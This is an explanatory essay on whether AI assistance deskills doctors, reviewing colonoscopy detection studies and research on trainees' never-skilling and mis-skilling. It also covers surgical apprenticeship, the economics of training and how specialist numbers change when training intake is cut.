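Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws the camera. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them during the procedure. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp.

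Hospitals can't count the adenomas an endoscopist misses, so they measure her performance by her adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards. The rate is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the adenomas and any she finds in a patient beyond the first.

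*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the software.

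Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. Ahmad, of University College London, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

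The missing adenomas seem to have been mostly minor ones. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show whether cancer detection changed.

### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, about a month after the software arrived, and the centres gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. If the centres had already seen the patients with the most worrying symptoms, those still waiting may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for this only roughly, because they divided patients into just two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and did not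 know why doctors had ordered 37% of the colonoscopies.

With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had only become careless when the software was off, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. So either the doctors had become worse even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. We can't tell which from the published figures.

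Endoscopists may also have rushed. An endoscopist who withdraws the camera faster sees less of the bowel, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no withdrawal times. However, the extra diagnostic patients may not have added to anyone's workload, since they replaced screening patients.

Some of the fall may also have occurred because the starting rates were high by chance. Detection rates fell most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, at the two centres where they had been highest. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers are most at risk. But one of those centres started at 39.7%, based on 199 patients, and a rate that high in one quarter will usually drop in the next, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the fall came from five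 female doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' combined rate fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would not change much in three months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, software is unlikely to have erased decades of skill in that time. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest this too when they describe doctors becoming less motivated and less focused. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled less over the screen when the software was on.

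A control group would have settled several of these questions, but every centre in the study got the software. Replying to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems about right.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and the same doctors worked with and without it. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

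Researchers tracked adenoma detection with a running total that compares each colonoscopy with an expected rate, so that a lasting decline shows up as a downward drift. Detection without the software did not decline. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of 25% or more got better at finding adenomas without the software, and those who started lower stayed about the same.

Henry and East questioned whether this was good news for patients in a letter titled *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They noted that doctors had found more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the kind closest to cancer, when the software was off. They think the software's boxes may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. According to the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without the software and 72 with it, a small difference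 given that the groups were the same size. They found 31 cancers without it and 16 with it, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25. The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so a doctor seems unlikely to overlook one because of a box elsewhere on the screen. Okumura thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching missed.

The Polish and Japanese results could both be right. People normally improve over three years of practice, and the Japanese study had no comparison group working without the software, so it shows only the net effect of practice and software. If practice raised detection by four points and the software lowered it by three, detection would still have risen. Or the Polish doctors may have done worse for the first few months of using the software, a dip that a three-year study would average out.

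Doctors also differ in how much they rely on the software. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, those in mid-career treated the software as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers found it distracting and switched it off. Doctors who ignore the software are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The interviews were few, but they make the Polish result a little more surprising, because doctors with 28 years' experience should have been the least dependent on the software. However, the Polish doctors' software came on whether they wanted it or not.

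### A trial that took the software away

The closest thing to a proper test of deskilling is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). Thirteen endoscopists did colonoscopies before they got the AI software, while they had it, and after it was removed. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry records this without waiting for a pathologist.

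| | Without the software | Comparison group that never used it | Detection without the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 doctors | On set dates, for three months | None | 28.4% before, 22.4% after |
| Japan, one centre | In half the rooms, for three years | None | No decline |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | After its removal | None | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

The experienced Norwegian doctors performed about as well after using the software as before. Three of them got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors showed no lasting change either. But allowing for chance variation between doctors, the experienced group's later rate could have been from about 23% to 31%, so the trial can't rule out a loss of five percentage points.

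It may also have been a weak test of dependence. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software on (26.7%) than before they had it, so perhaps they paid it little attention. The study also did not count the smallest polyps, which the software is best at finding.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If that is right, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but become less vigilant, and if a hospital's software broke down for a month, its doctors would perform worse for a week or two and then recover.

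Researchers could settle the question by randomly giving the software to some experienced endoscopists and not others, then measuring how well all of them perform without it. They would need nearly 7,000 unassisted colonoscopies for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point loss, and more once they allowed for differences between doctors. A large health system could easily run such a trial.

### Other specialties

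There is very little evidence of deskilling outside colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched across medicine and found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, the British Society of Echocardiography warns of deskilling in heart scanning but presents no measurements of its own members' skills. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected help from software, which again suggests reduced attention rather than lost knowledge. The American radiologists who rejected fewer and fewer of their software's blood clot alerts may have been losing skill, but nobody tested them without the software.

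The clearest case of forgetting comes from accountancy. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was gone, the accountants no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The system had done those tasks for them, whereas an endoscopist with detection software still watches the whole video and finds most polyps herself. Evidence from colonoscopy may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for radiologists if a model takes over most of their mammograms and they stop seeing those images.

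### What the help is worth

How much a loss of skill matters depends on how much the model helps when doctors have it and how often they have to work without it. The best estimate of the benefit comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave detection software to randomly chosen hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists.

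| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 sites with the software | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 sites without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

The software therefore added about five points. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, endoscopists improved at every starting level, including those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Of those who started below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it with the software, compared with 20% at the other sites.

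The study has no record of which colonoscopies the doctors did with the software on, so it did not measure deskilling. But the 54.9% covers every colonoscopy at those sites, including any done with the software off, so it already reflects any loss of skill. If doctors there became worse without the software, the loss was too small to cancel the gain.

Budzyń and colleagues worry that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. If the doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and not for others, and get worse without it, the trial will overstate the software's benefit. In Poland, detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than detection without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced. The veterans' study also avoids this problem, because the doctors at its comparison sites did not have the software.

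Suppose the software raises the detection rate by five percentage points when it is on, and doctors used to it detect six points less when it is off, as in Poland. If it is off for one colonoscopy in ten, overall detection is still 3.9 points higher than if the hospital had never bought it. The losses would outweigh the gains only if it were off more than 45% of the time, or more than 25% if long use increased the loss to 15 points. Few hospitals outside a trial would have the software off so often. In the Polish centres, it was off for 47% of colonoscopies after its introduction.

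Finding more adenomas may not mean fewer cancers, though. With the software, the veterans' hospitals did not find more cancers or more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, the extra finds were mostly tiny adenomas. An analysis of American health records, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), is more encouraging. It linked AI to nearly half the rate of interval bowel cancers, but it shares the Polish study's weakness of comparing patients with those treated in earlier years. No randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. A large European one is under way (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts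 adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

If the extra adenomas that the software helps find are harmless, the software is less valuable. The skill that Polish doctors may have lost would also matter less, because they kept finding advanced adenomas at the same rate.

### Does it make human review worthless?

People who want AI to work alone can argue that if doctors who rely on a model lose the ability to check it, their review is a formality, and patients would be better off without its cost and the mistaken overrides. Emanuel and his co-authors in JAMA expect doctors to lose this ability.

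The colonoscopy figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Even taken at face value, they show that the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. Take the earlier example of a model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a doctor who corrects 20 of them. If she loses a fifth of her ability, she corrects 16. If she also overturns 18 correct answers in both cases, her review goes from slightly useful to slightly harmful. A loss of this size can therefore make a marginal review harmful, but a clearly useful review would remain useful. The accountants' experience suggests that a much larger loss is possible after ten years, and no study of doctors has run that long.

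The argument that deskilling favours replacing doctors is also somewhat circular, because removing a doctor from the task would certainly end her skill. Deskilling can justify replacing her only if nobody will need that skill again. That depends on how well the model performs alone, which evidence of doctors' decline can't establish. In colonoscopy the question hardly arises yet, because someone still has to steer the camera and cut out the polyp.

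### Would limiting use protect the skill?

Those who prefer augmentation tend to conclude the opposite, that hospitals should limit how much doctors use the model. Siddique suggests that endoscopists spend some time practising with the AI off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, also propose scheduled practice without AI, either on patients or in simulation.

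The Polish centres were already doing something close to this. Their endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, and detection fell in those procedures. If the fall was real, time without AI was not enough to prevent it. Doctors in Japan also alternated, and they kept their skill. Deskilling itself is unproven, and so is this remedy, because nobody has compared doctors who alternate with doctors who always have the software.

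But if a hospital did a tenth of its colonoscopies without the software, then at the veterans' rates about 50 in every 10,000 patients would go home with an adenoma that the software would have helped to find. Doctors could avoid this risk to patients by practising on recorded videos, and could learn at once what they had missed, but they couldn't practise washing the bowel or looking behind its folds.

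Van de Sande and colleagues are more persuasive on measurement. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal any loss of skill before people debated how to fix it. They also think "skill reallocation" is a better name for what happened in Poland. When software flags polyps, an endoscopist can put more effort into exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. That would be a good exchange, but if it had happened in Poland, detection with the software on should have exceeded the rate before it was introduced, and it did not.

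### Skills that medicine no longer needs

Patients are not always worse off when doctors lose a skill. Doctors once diagnosed diabetes by tasting urine, and they can no longer do so, but laboratories measure sugar more accurately. Laboratories can also check their equipment against samples of known concentration, so no one needs the old skill to detect errors in the new method.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes a more recent example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive. He used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because they can now treat many of those complications through the same small cuts. This is one surgeon's recollection, not a count of complications, and surgeons still have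 to open some patients up. But it shows how a skill can safely fade once surgeons can fix the new method's failures without it.

A surgeon who hits a blood vessel knows at once, but an endoscopist may not notice when the software misses a polyp. The bowel looks normal, and the patient may learn of the miss only when a cancer appears years later. Until hospitals have another way to detect such misses, the main check on the software is the endoscopist's own ability to spot polyps.

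The software also replaces only part of an endoscopist's skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, warn that endoscopists may start looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They add that current devices don't warn doctors who withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the lining out of view. An endoscopist who always had the software on could get worse at spotting small adenomas without much harm, but she would still need to inspect the bowel thoroughly and recognise the flat lesions that the software did not help doctors find at the veterans' hospitals.

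## How trainees learn, and what happens when the model does the routine work

The Polish endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience when they started using the software, so they had a skill to lose. A doctor who trains with the software from her first day may never acquire that skill, in which case she can't recover it by working without the software for a few weeks. The hospital may not notice for years, because a resident who works well with the software can look much like one who has learned the job.

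### How a resident learns to read scans

In her first month, a radiology resident takes far longer to read a chest X-ray than a consultant does. She writes a report of what she sees, then a senior radiologist reviews the images and tells her what she got wrong. Once her reports need little correction, the hospital gives her harder scans and, later, night shifts on her own.

Much of the routine work is dull, because most scans are normal or show something common. But according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), experienced radiologists develop their sense of what looks wrong by reading thousands of normal scans as well as thousands of abnormal ones. A resident who has seen few healthy lungs can't know how much they vary.

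Trainees also learn more if they write down their own opinion before seeing the senior's. If a resident calls an X-ray normal and the senior then shows her a tumour behind the heart, she learns that she forgets to search there. If she had read the senior's report first, she would have learned only that this patient had a tumour.

What a model takes away from this training depends on where it enters.

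| What the model does | What the resident still does | What she may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the report | Compares the draft with the images | To search a scan and form an opinion unprompted |
| Clears the normal scans | Reads the suspicious ones | How much healthy people vary |
| Replaces the second reader | Reads without a human partner once she qualifies | How a colleague would have read the same case |
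| Checks her finished report | Everything she did before | Little, if a senior still explains the corrections |

Trainees gain some advantages when software clears the normal scans. At the rates in the AITIC trial in Córdoba, a trainee who read 5,000 cases would see about 30 cancers in an unsorted list and 100 in the list that the software left for radiologists, so she would learn sooner what cancer looks like. But women on the sorted list were three times as likely to need a recall, so she might recall too many women if she later worked somewhere without the software.

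### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Berzin and Topol list never-skilling and mis-skilling alongside deskilling in a *Lancet* extract quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2025). According to Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, Ke and colleagues define never-skilling in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article as a failure to develop basic competence during training because AI does too much of the reasoning. Including the cause in the definition matters because residents can also fail to learn when their hospital is too busy to teach them.

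Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's performance with her own earlier performance. Never-skilled residents have no better earlier performance to compare with, so researchers have to compare them with residents who trained without the model, and test both groups without it. Mis-skilling may hardly change a resident's average score, so researchers have to look for the model's particular mistakes in work she does alone.

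Ke and colleagues base their warning on theories of learning and on early results from outside medicine. One theory is that effort that slows a learner during practice also helps her remember. Greengrass applies this idea to "illness scripts", the mental pictures doctors build of how each disease usually appears. He argues that a resident may never form the script for an unfamiliar illness if a model distinguishes it from others for her. The risk may be greatest in ambiguous cases, where she gets the most help.

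Some teachers think they already see the habit forming. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, Youngjin Cho, who teaches medical students in Georgia, describes students who go straight to a chatbot when a question comes up in small-group discussion. This doesn't show that they learn less, since earlier students went straight to a search engine or a textbook.

### Scores with the model and scores without it

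Suppose a resident who trained with a model gets 90% of cases right with its help and 65% without it, while a resident who trained without it gets 75% unaided. The first resident's drop from 90% to 65% mostly shows that the model is useful. The harm to her training is the ten-point gap between her unaided score and the other resident's. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) also distinguishes a person who has changed from one who is missing a useful tool.

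Many studies of trainees measure only how they perform while the model is available. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes trainees who correctly diagnosed 55% of brain MRI scans with AI and 30% without it. In a Danish study reported by the AAMC, AI raised experienced endoscopists' detection rate by more than 12% but did not significantly help inexperienced ones.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. According to EndoAI (2026), students answered 21% of questions correctly without an explanation from AI, 23% with a correct explanation and 9% with a misleading one. Both kinds of explanation made them more confident. The students judged the AI's reasoning poorly, but the trial doesn't show whether they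 would have repeated the AI's mistakes a week later.

Doctors may be harder to mislead than lay people. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21% but left physicians' accuracy unchanged. Resistance increased with clinical experience. If doctors gain that resistance by deciding thousands of cases themselves, a resident who skips those cases will be poor at catching a model's errors. But experience doesn't guarantee resistance, since the trained doctors in Qazi's trial accepted serious errors.

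The most direct evidence of mis-skilling comes from *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 86 medical students learned to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The rule was that a patient had the disease if one colour predominated and was healthy if the other did. After a short test on the rule, half of the students classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half classified them alone. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Both groups then classified 25 new samples without help.

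Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that students who had used the AI were wrong on 26% of new samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 1% for students who had not. On evenly split samples, which had no right answer, the students who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group. They made slightly fewer mistakes than the other group on everything else. They therefore seem to have learned the AI's wrong threshold, even though they knew the rule and could have applied it by looking at the samples.

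The students could learn this error because the AI made it every time. Random errors would have given them no pattern to copy. The result is worrying because real models also miss some things consistently, such as a type of tumour that was rare in their training images. But the second round came straight after the first, and nobody told the students which answers were wrong. A resident whose senior corrects her might stop making the error within days.

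Cabitza and Vicente tested such feedback in a later experiment with 289 medical students, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Students who had practised with AI advice alone later diagnosed 48% of the cases that depended on a hidden criterion correctly without help. Those who were also told after each practice case whether they and the AI were right scored 56%. But every hidden-criterion case was positive, so students could have scored better just by calling more cases positive. The feedback group did worse on cases with known criteria (74% against 78%), and the two groups' overall scores were nearly the same.

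Researchers have run larger experiments outside medicine. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school mathematics classes an ordinary chatbot for practice and others a chatbot set up as a tutor. Both raised practice scores, the tutor by more than twice as much. In an exam taken without AI minutes later, the tutor group did about as well as students who had never been given AI. The ordinary chatbot group did somewhat worse, but when Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied methods suited to the small number of classrooms, the evidence for that harm was no longer convincing. The evidence still supports the finding that students can do much better in practice without learning noticeably more.

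Two other experiments on brief use of AI had conflicting results on harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with AI and then lost access to it. They solved fewer of the next problems than people who had never had it, and gave up on more of them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants, especially less educated ones, kept some of their gains after losing access to AI, and there was no sign of harm. But the unaided questions were about the task that participants had just completed with AI, so they might have remembered answers without learning a skill.

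Over longer periods, the evidence leans towards harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. The study was not randomised, and teenagers who copy homework are an imperfect guide to residents who will soon work alone.

### When the model gives feedback

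Results are better when the trainee does the work and the model comments on it. *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* reports a randomised trial at the University of Münster in which all the students interviewed AI-simulated patients, and half also received AI feedback on their decisions after each interview. The feedback group made better clinical decisions. Both groups practised on the same cases, so practice alone can't explain the difference.

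In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, students practised on a robot that played the patient, and some received AI feedback as well as seminars with experts. In a later practical examination, 96.7% of the students who received AI feedback passed, compared with 79.6% of the others. The researchers did not assign the feedback at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The gains were in history-taking and communication, which are different skills from finding a faint tumour on a scan.

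The evidence for image reading is thinner. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a breast ultrasound trial in which residents who studied alone scored 38, those who learned with detection software scored 52, and those taught in person by an expert scored 54. This suggests that software can do some of an expert's teaching, but the trial had only 12 residents.

In the studies that *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reviews, students who trained with AI got better at finding hip fractures, but others who trained with AI on chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The hip students practised on 100 cases and the chest students on only 15. The hip students also had only to decide whether a fracture was present, while a chest X-ray can show many things. A hospital that hopes to replace ordinary cases with AI teaching may therefore need many teaching cases.

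Human teachers still seem to help. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents scored highest when they used a chatbot and then discussed the material with a teacher. The test came soon after the teaching and did not measure how well the residents handled the ultrasound probe.

### Surgeons who watched the robot

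Surgeon-controlled robots are the clearest example of technology pushing trainees out of medical work. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane observed open and robotic surgery at five hospitals for two years and interviewed surgeons at 13 others.

In open prostate surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone to help operate. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who leads part of the operation while the senior surgeon guides her, then closes the wound while a junior resident watches and adds the last stitches. With the robot, the senior surgeon can do the whole operation from a console. The resident rarely operates for more than 15 minutes in four hours, and if she makes a mistake, the senior surgeon takes back control by tapping a screen. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

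Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent. They did so by specialising early at the expense of general training, rehearsing with simulators and videos, and operating with little supervision. Some sought out senior surgeons who were less skilled with the robot and so more willing to let them operate. Senior surgeons kept the controls with good reason, because residents were slower and made more mistakes, and not because anyone had decided to stop training them.

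Much the same could happen to a resident who drafts reports more slowly than a model does. But a scan can be read more than once, whereas an operation such as removing a prostate can't be repeated on the same patient. After a model reports a scan, the resident can still read it herself and compare her answer with the biopsy a month later. She mainly loses time, a senior's attention, and the experience of giving an opinion that affects a patient, so radiology training should be easier to repair than surgical training.

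Surgical training has also changed since Beane's study. Some hospitals now have a second console, so the resident and the senior surgeon can pass control back and forth. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* describes one programme whose trainees were more satisfied with the new system, and a simulation with 40 novices in which the second console made no significant difference to how quickly they tied knots. Residents may also underestimate their own role. In *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) compared residents' estimates with console records at one American programme and found that the residents had done more than they thought.

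### Who pays for an apprenticeship

A hospital that trains a resident gives her senior doctors' time and gets useful work in return. If an AI model does that work for less, the hospital has less reason to train her. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) describes this bargain mathematically. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains the assumptions behind it. The apprentice can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so he works for less than his output is worth. The master therefore has a reason to teach slowly.

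AI does simple tasks almost for free, so a beginner has less to offer in exchange for training. It also makes a skilled apprentice more productive, so training is worth more. Garicano and Rayo found that the apprenticeship is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if the value an expert produces with AI is more than *e* (about 2.7) times what AI produces alone.

A simplified version shows where that number comes from. Suppose the apprentice is unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever his current skill is worth. He stays only if full expertise later is worth at least as much to him as leaving now. If money loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting, the master earns most by teaching him enough at the start to produce 37% of an expert's output (1/*e*) and spreading the rest over ten years. AI that produces less than 37% of an expert's output doesn't change this plan.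 If AI alone produces 60%, the master has only the remaining 40% to teach, training shrinks to about five years, and the master may decide it isn't worth offering.

Each hospital also has a reason to let others do the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano names this problem after the economist Gary Becker, who argued that firms underinvest in general skills because rivals can hire the people they train. Suppose a hospital trains four specialists a year and one of them stays. If it trains only two, it saves the full cost of training the other two but loses, on average, half a future specialist of its own, while other hospitals lose one and a half. If every hospital does this, all of them run short of specialists.

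The model fits medicine less well than it fits law firms, where clients pay for junior lawyers' work. Public money covers much of the cost of training doctors. Medicare pays part of the cost of residents at American teaching hospitals, and the NHS pays for training posts in England. A hospital funded this way doesn't have to recover the whole cost from a resident's routine work. Governments also have a reason, which a single hospital lacks, to consider the country's future supply of doctors.

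This is a strong reply to the claim that hospitals will stop hiring residents, but a weaker one to the claim that residents will learn less. Beane's trainees had posts at leading teaching hospitals and still spent most of the operation watching. A grant can pay a resident's salary without giving a busy radiologist any reason to spend an hour with her on scans that a model has already reported. Rules also largely fix the length of a residency, so a hospital can't cut it from ten years to five, as the master does in the simplified model, and the resident would more likely serve the full term but learn less.

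The apprenticeship argument also depends on routine work teaching something a future expert will need. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), another economic model, assumes that it mostly doesn't. In this model, practicing tasks the tool does well gives juniors only a fluency the tool already supplies, and they become experts by doing tasks where the tool is unreliable. If that is right, hospitals can safely automate the easy work as long as they give residents some of the hard work to do unaided and accept that residents will do it less well than a senior would.

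Radiology residents seem to need some routine work, because radiologists use their knowledge of normal scans to recognise the difficult abnormal ones. But residents probably don't need to practise measuring nodules by hand a thousand times. Hospitals should therefore decide task by task which routine work to keep for them.

### Half the intake

Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists in some field, 4% of them retire each year, and training takes ten years. The country has to take in 40 trainees a year to keep the number of specialists steady. It then decides that models will do much of the work and halves the intake to 20.

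| Year | Specialists | Needed if demand stays the same | Needed if demand falls 1% a year | Needed if demand falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 904 | 817 |
| 20 | 832 | 1,000 | 818 | 668 |
| 30 | 721 | 1,000 | 740 | 545 |

The number of specialists stays the same for ten years, because the trainees who started before the cut are still qualifying. It then drops to about 830 by year 20 and 720 by year 30. If the country restores the intake in year 20, the extra specialists don't start to qualify until year 30. To get back to 1,000 by year 40, it would have to take in about 62 trainees a year from year 20, with fewer and fewer specialists to teach them.

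Restoring the intake at the first sign of a shortage helps only a little. In year 12 the country has about 960 specialists, a shortage that most hospitals could cover with overtime. Even if the country restores the intake that year, the number falls to about 806 by year 22.

None of this is a problem if models reduce demand quickly enough. If demand falls by 1% a year, halving the intake is nearly right. If it falls by 2%, the country has too many specialists even after the cut, and keeping the old intake would have meant training hundreds of doctors for jobs that no longer existed. That would be expensive, and hard on the doctors. But a surplus is usually easier to deal with than a shortage, because doctors can retrain, work fewer hours or retire early, whereas training a new specialist takes at least ten years. A country with a shortage could hire from abroad, unless other countries had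 made the same cut.

A government setting the number of training places has to guess the demand for specialists a decade ahead. Hinton's 2016 advice shows how badly this can go, because a student who followed it and avoided radiology would otherwise have been finishing training about now, in the middle of a shortage. The safest course is probably to cut places slowly, and only after models have reduced the hours specialists work, rather than on the basis of a forecast.

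Students can also reduce the intake by avoiding a specialty they expect AI to take over. If 200 people apply for 40 posts and half lose interest, the country still fills every post, although it has less choice. But if only 60 apply and half lose interest, ten posts stay empty. Filled posts are therefore a better measure than applications, which can fall a long way before the country trains fewer specialists.

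Outside medicine, generative AI may already be hurting beginners' job prospects. Kellogg Insight reports that hiring has fallen for entry-level workers, but not experienced ones, in the occupations most exposed to it. In Silicon Continent, Garicano reports that unemployment among new American graduates has risen 30% since the pandemic, compared with 18% for all workers, but he calls this the weakest kind of correlation. Medicine differs because governments and professional bodies largely set the number of training posts.

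The calculation only counts doctors, so never-skilling wouldn't affect it. If the country kept training 40 people a year but each learned much less, it would still have 1,000 specialists in year 30.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most popular proposal is that trainees should form an opinion before they see the model's. Wu wants residents to interpret an image independently, with the AI as a second reader. The BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares a trainee who always starts from the AI's list of diagnoses to someone who learns to drive with the autopilot on. The proposal is easy to implement, since the software only has to hide its output until the resident has saved her report, and it preserves her chance to discover her own mistakes. But the evidence is indirect. Vicente's students saw the AI's answer first and picked up its error, but no group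 answered first. Everett's trial compared the two orders in practising doctors, but it measured how well they answered with the model's help, not what they could do afterwards.

El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, propose practice sessions without digital aids, where trainees would be allowed some inefficiency and risk. A senior clinician would have to check the work to protect patients from that risk. Ke and colleagues would go further and keep AI out of students' reasoning until they are competent without it, then introduce it under guidance. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting access until trainees have basic clinical skills.

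These proposals rest mainly on theory, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling is limited. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether the proposals would work, because they tested whether doctors keep a skill, while beginners need the sessions to acquire one. A long ban would also keep residents from learning where models fail, which they need to know because they will work with models for most of their careers.

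Practice on archived cases with known outcomes has the best support. The trials of feedback suggest that trainees learn when they commit to an answer and then find out whether it was right, and with archived cases they can see at once what a biopsy or three years of follow-up showed. Because the answers don't come from the model, trainees are also less likely to inherit its errors. A trainee who takes two minutes over each mammogram can read 5,000 archived cases in about four working weeks. Her teacher can include plenty of normal scans to keep the mix realistic, and extra cases of whatever she tends to miss. Wu suggests that AI could find patterns in what a trainee misses by analysing thousands of her past readings, more than any supervisor could follow.

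An archive can't teach everything, though. Beane argues that learners need to struggle with real rather than simulated work, so that they can make mistakes and recover from them. A resident reading an archived scan can't phone the surgeon to ask what he felt during the examination, and she knows that no patient will suffer if she is wrong. Archives suit mammography better than general practice, because the answer in mammography is usually on the image.

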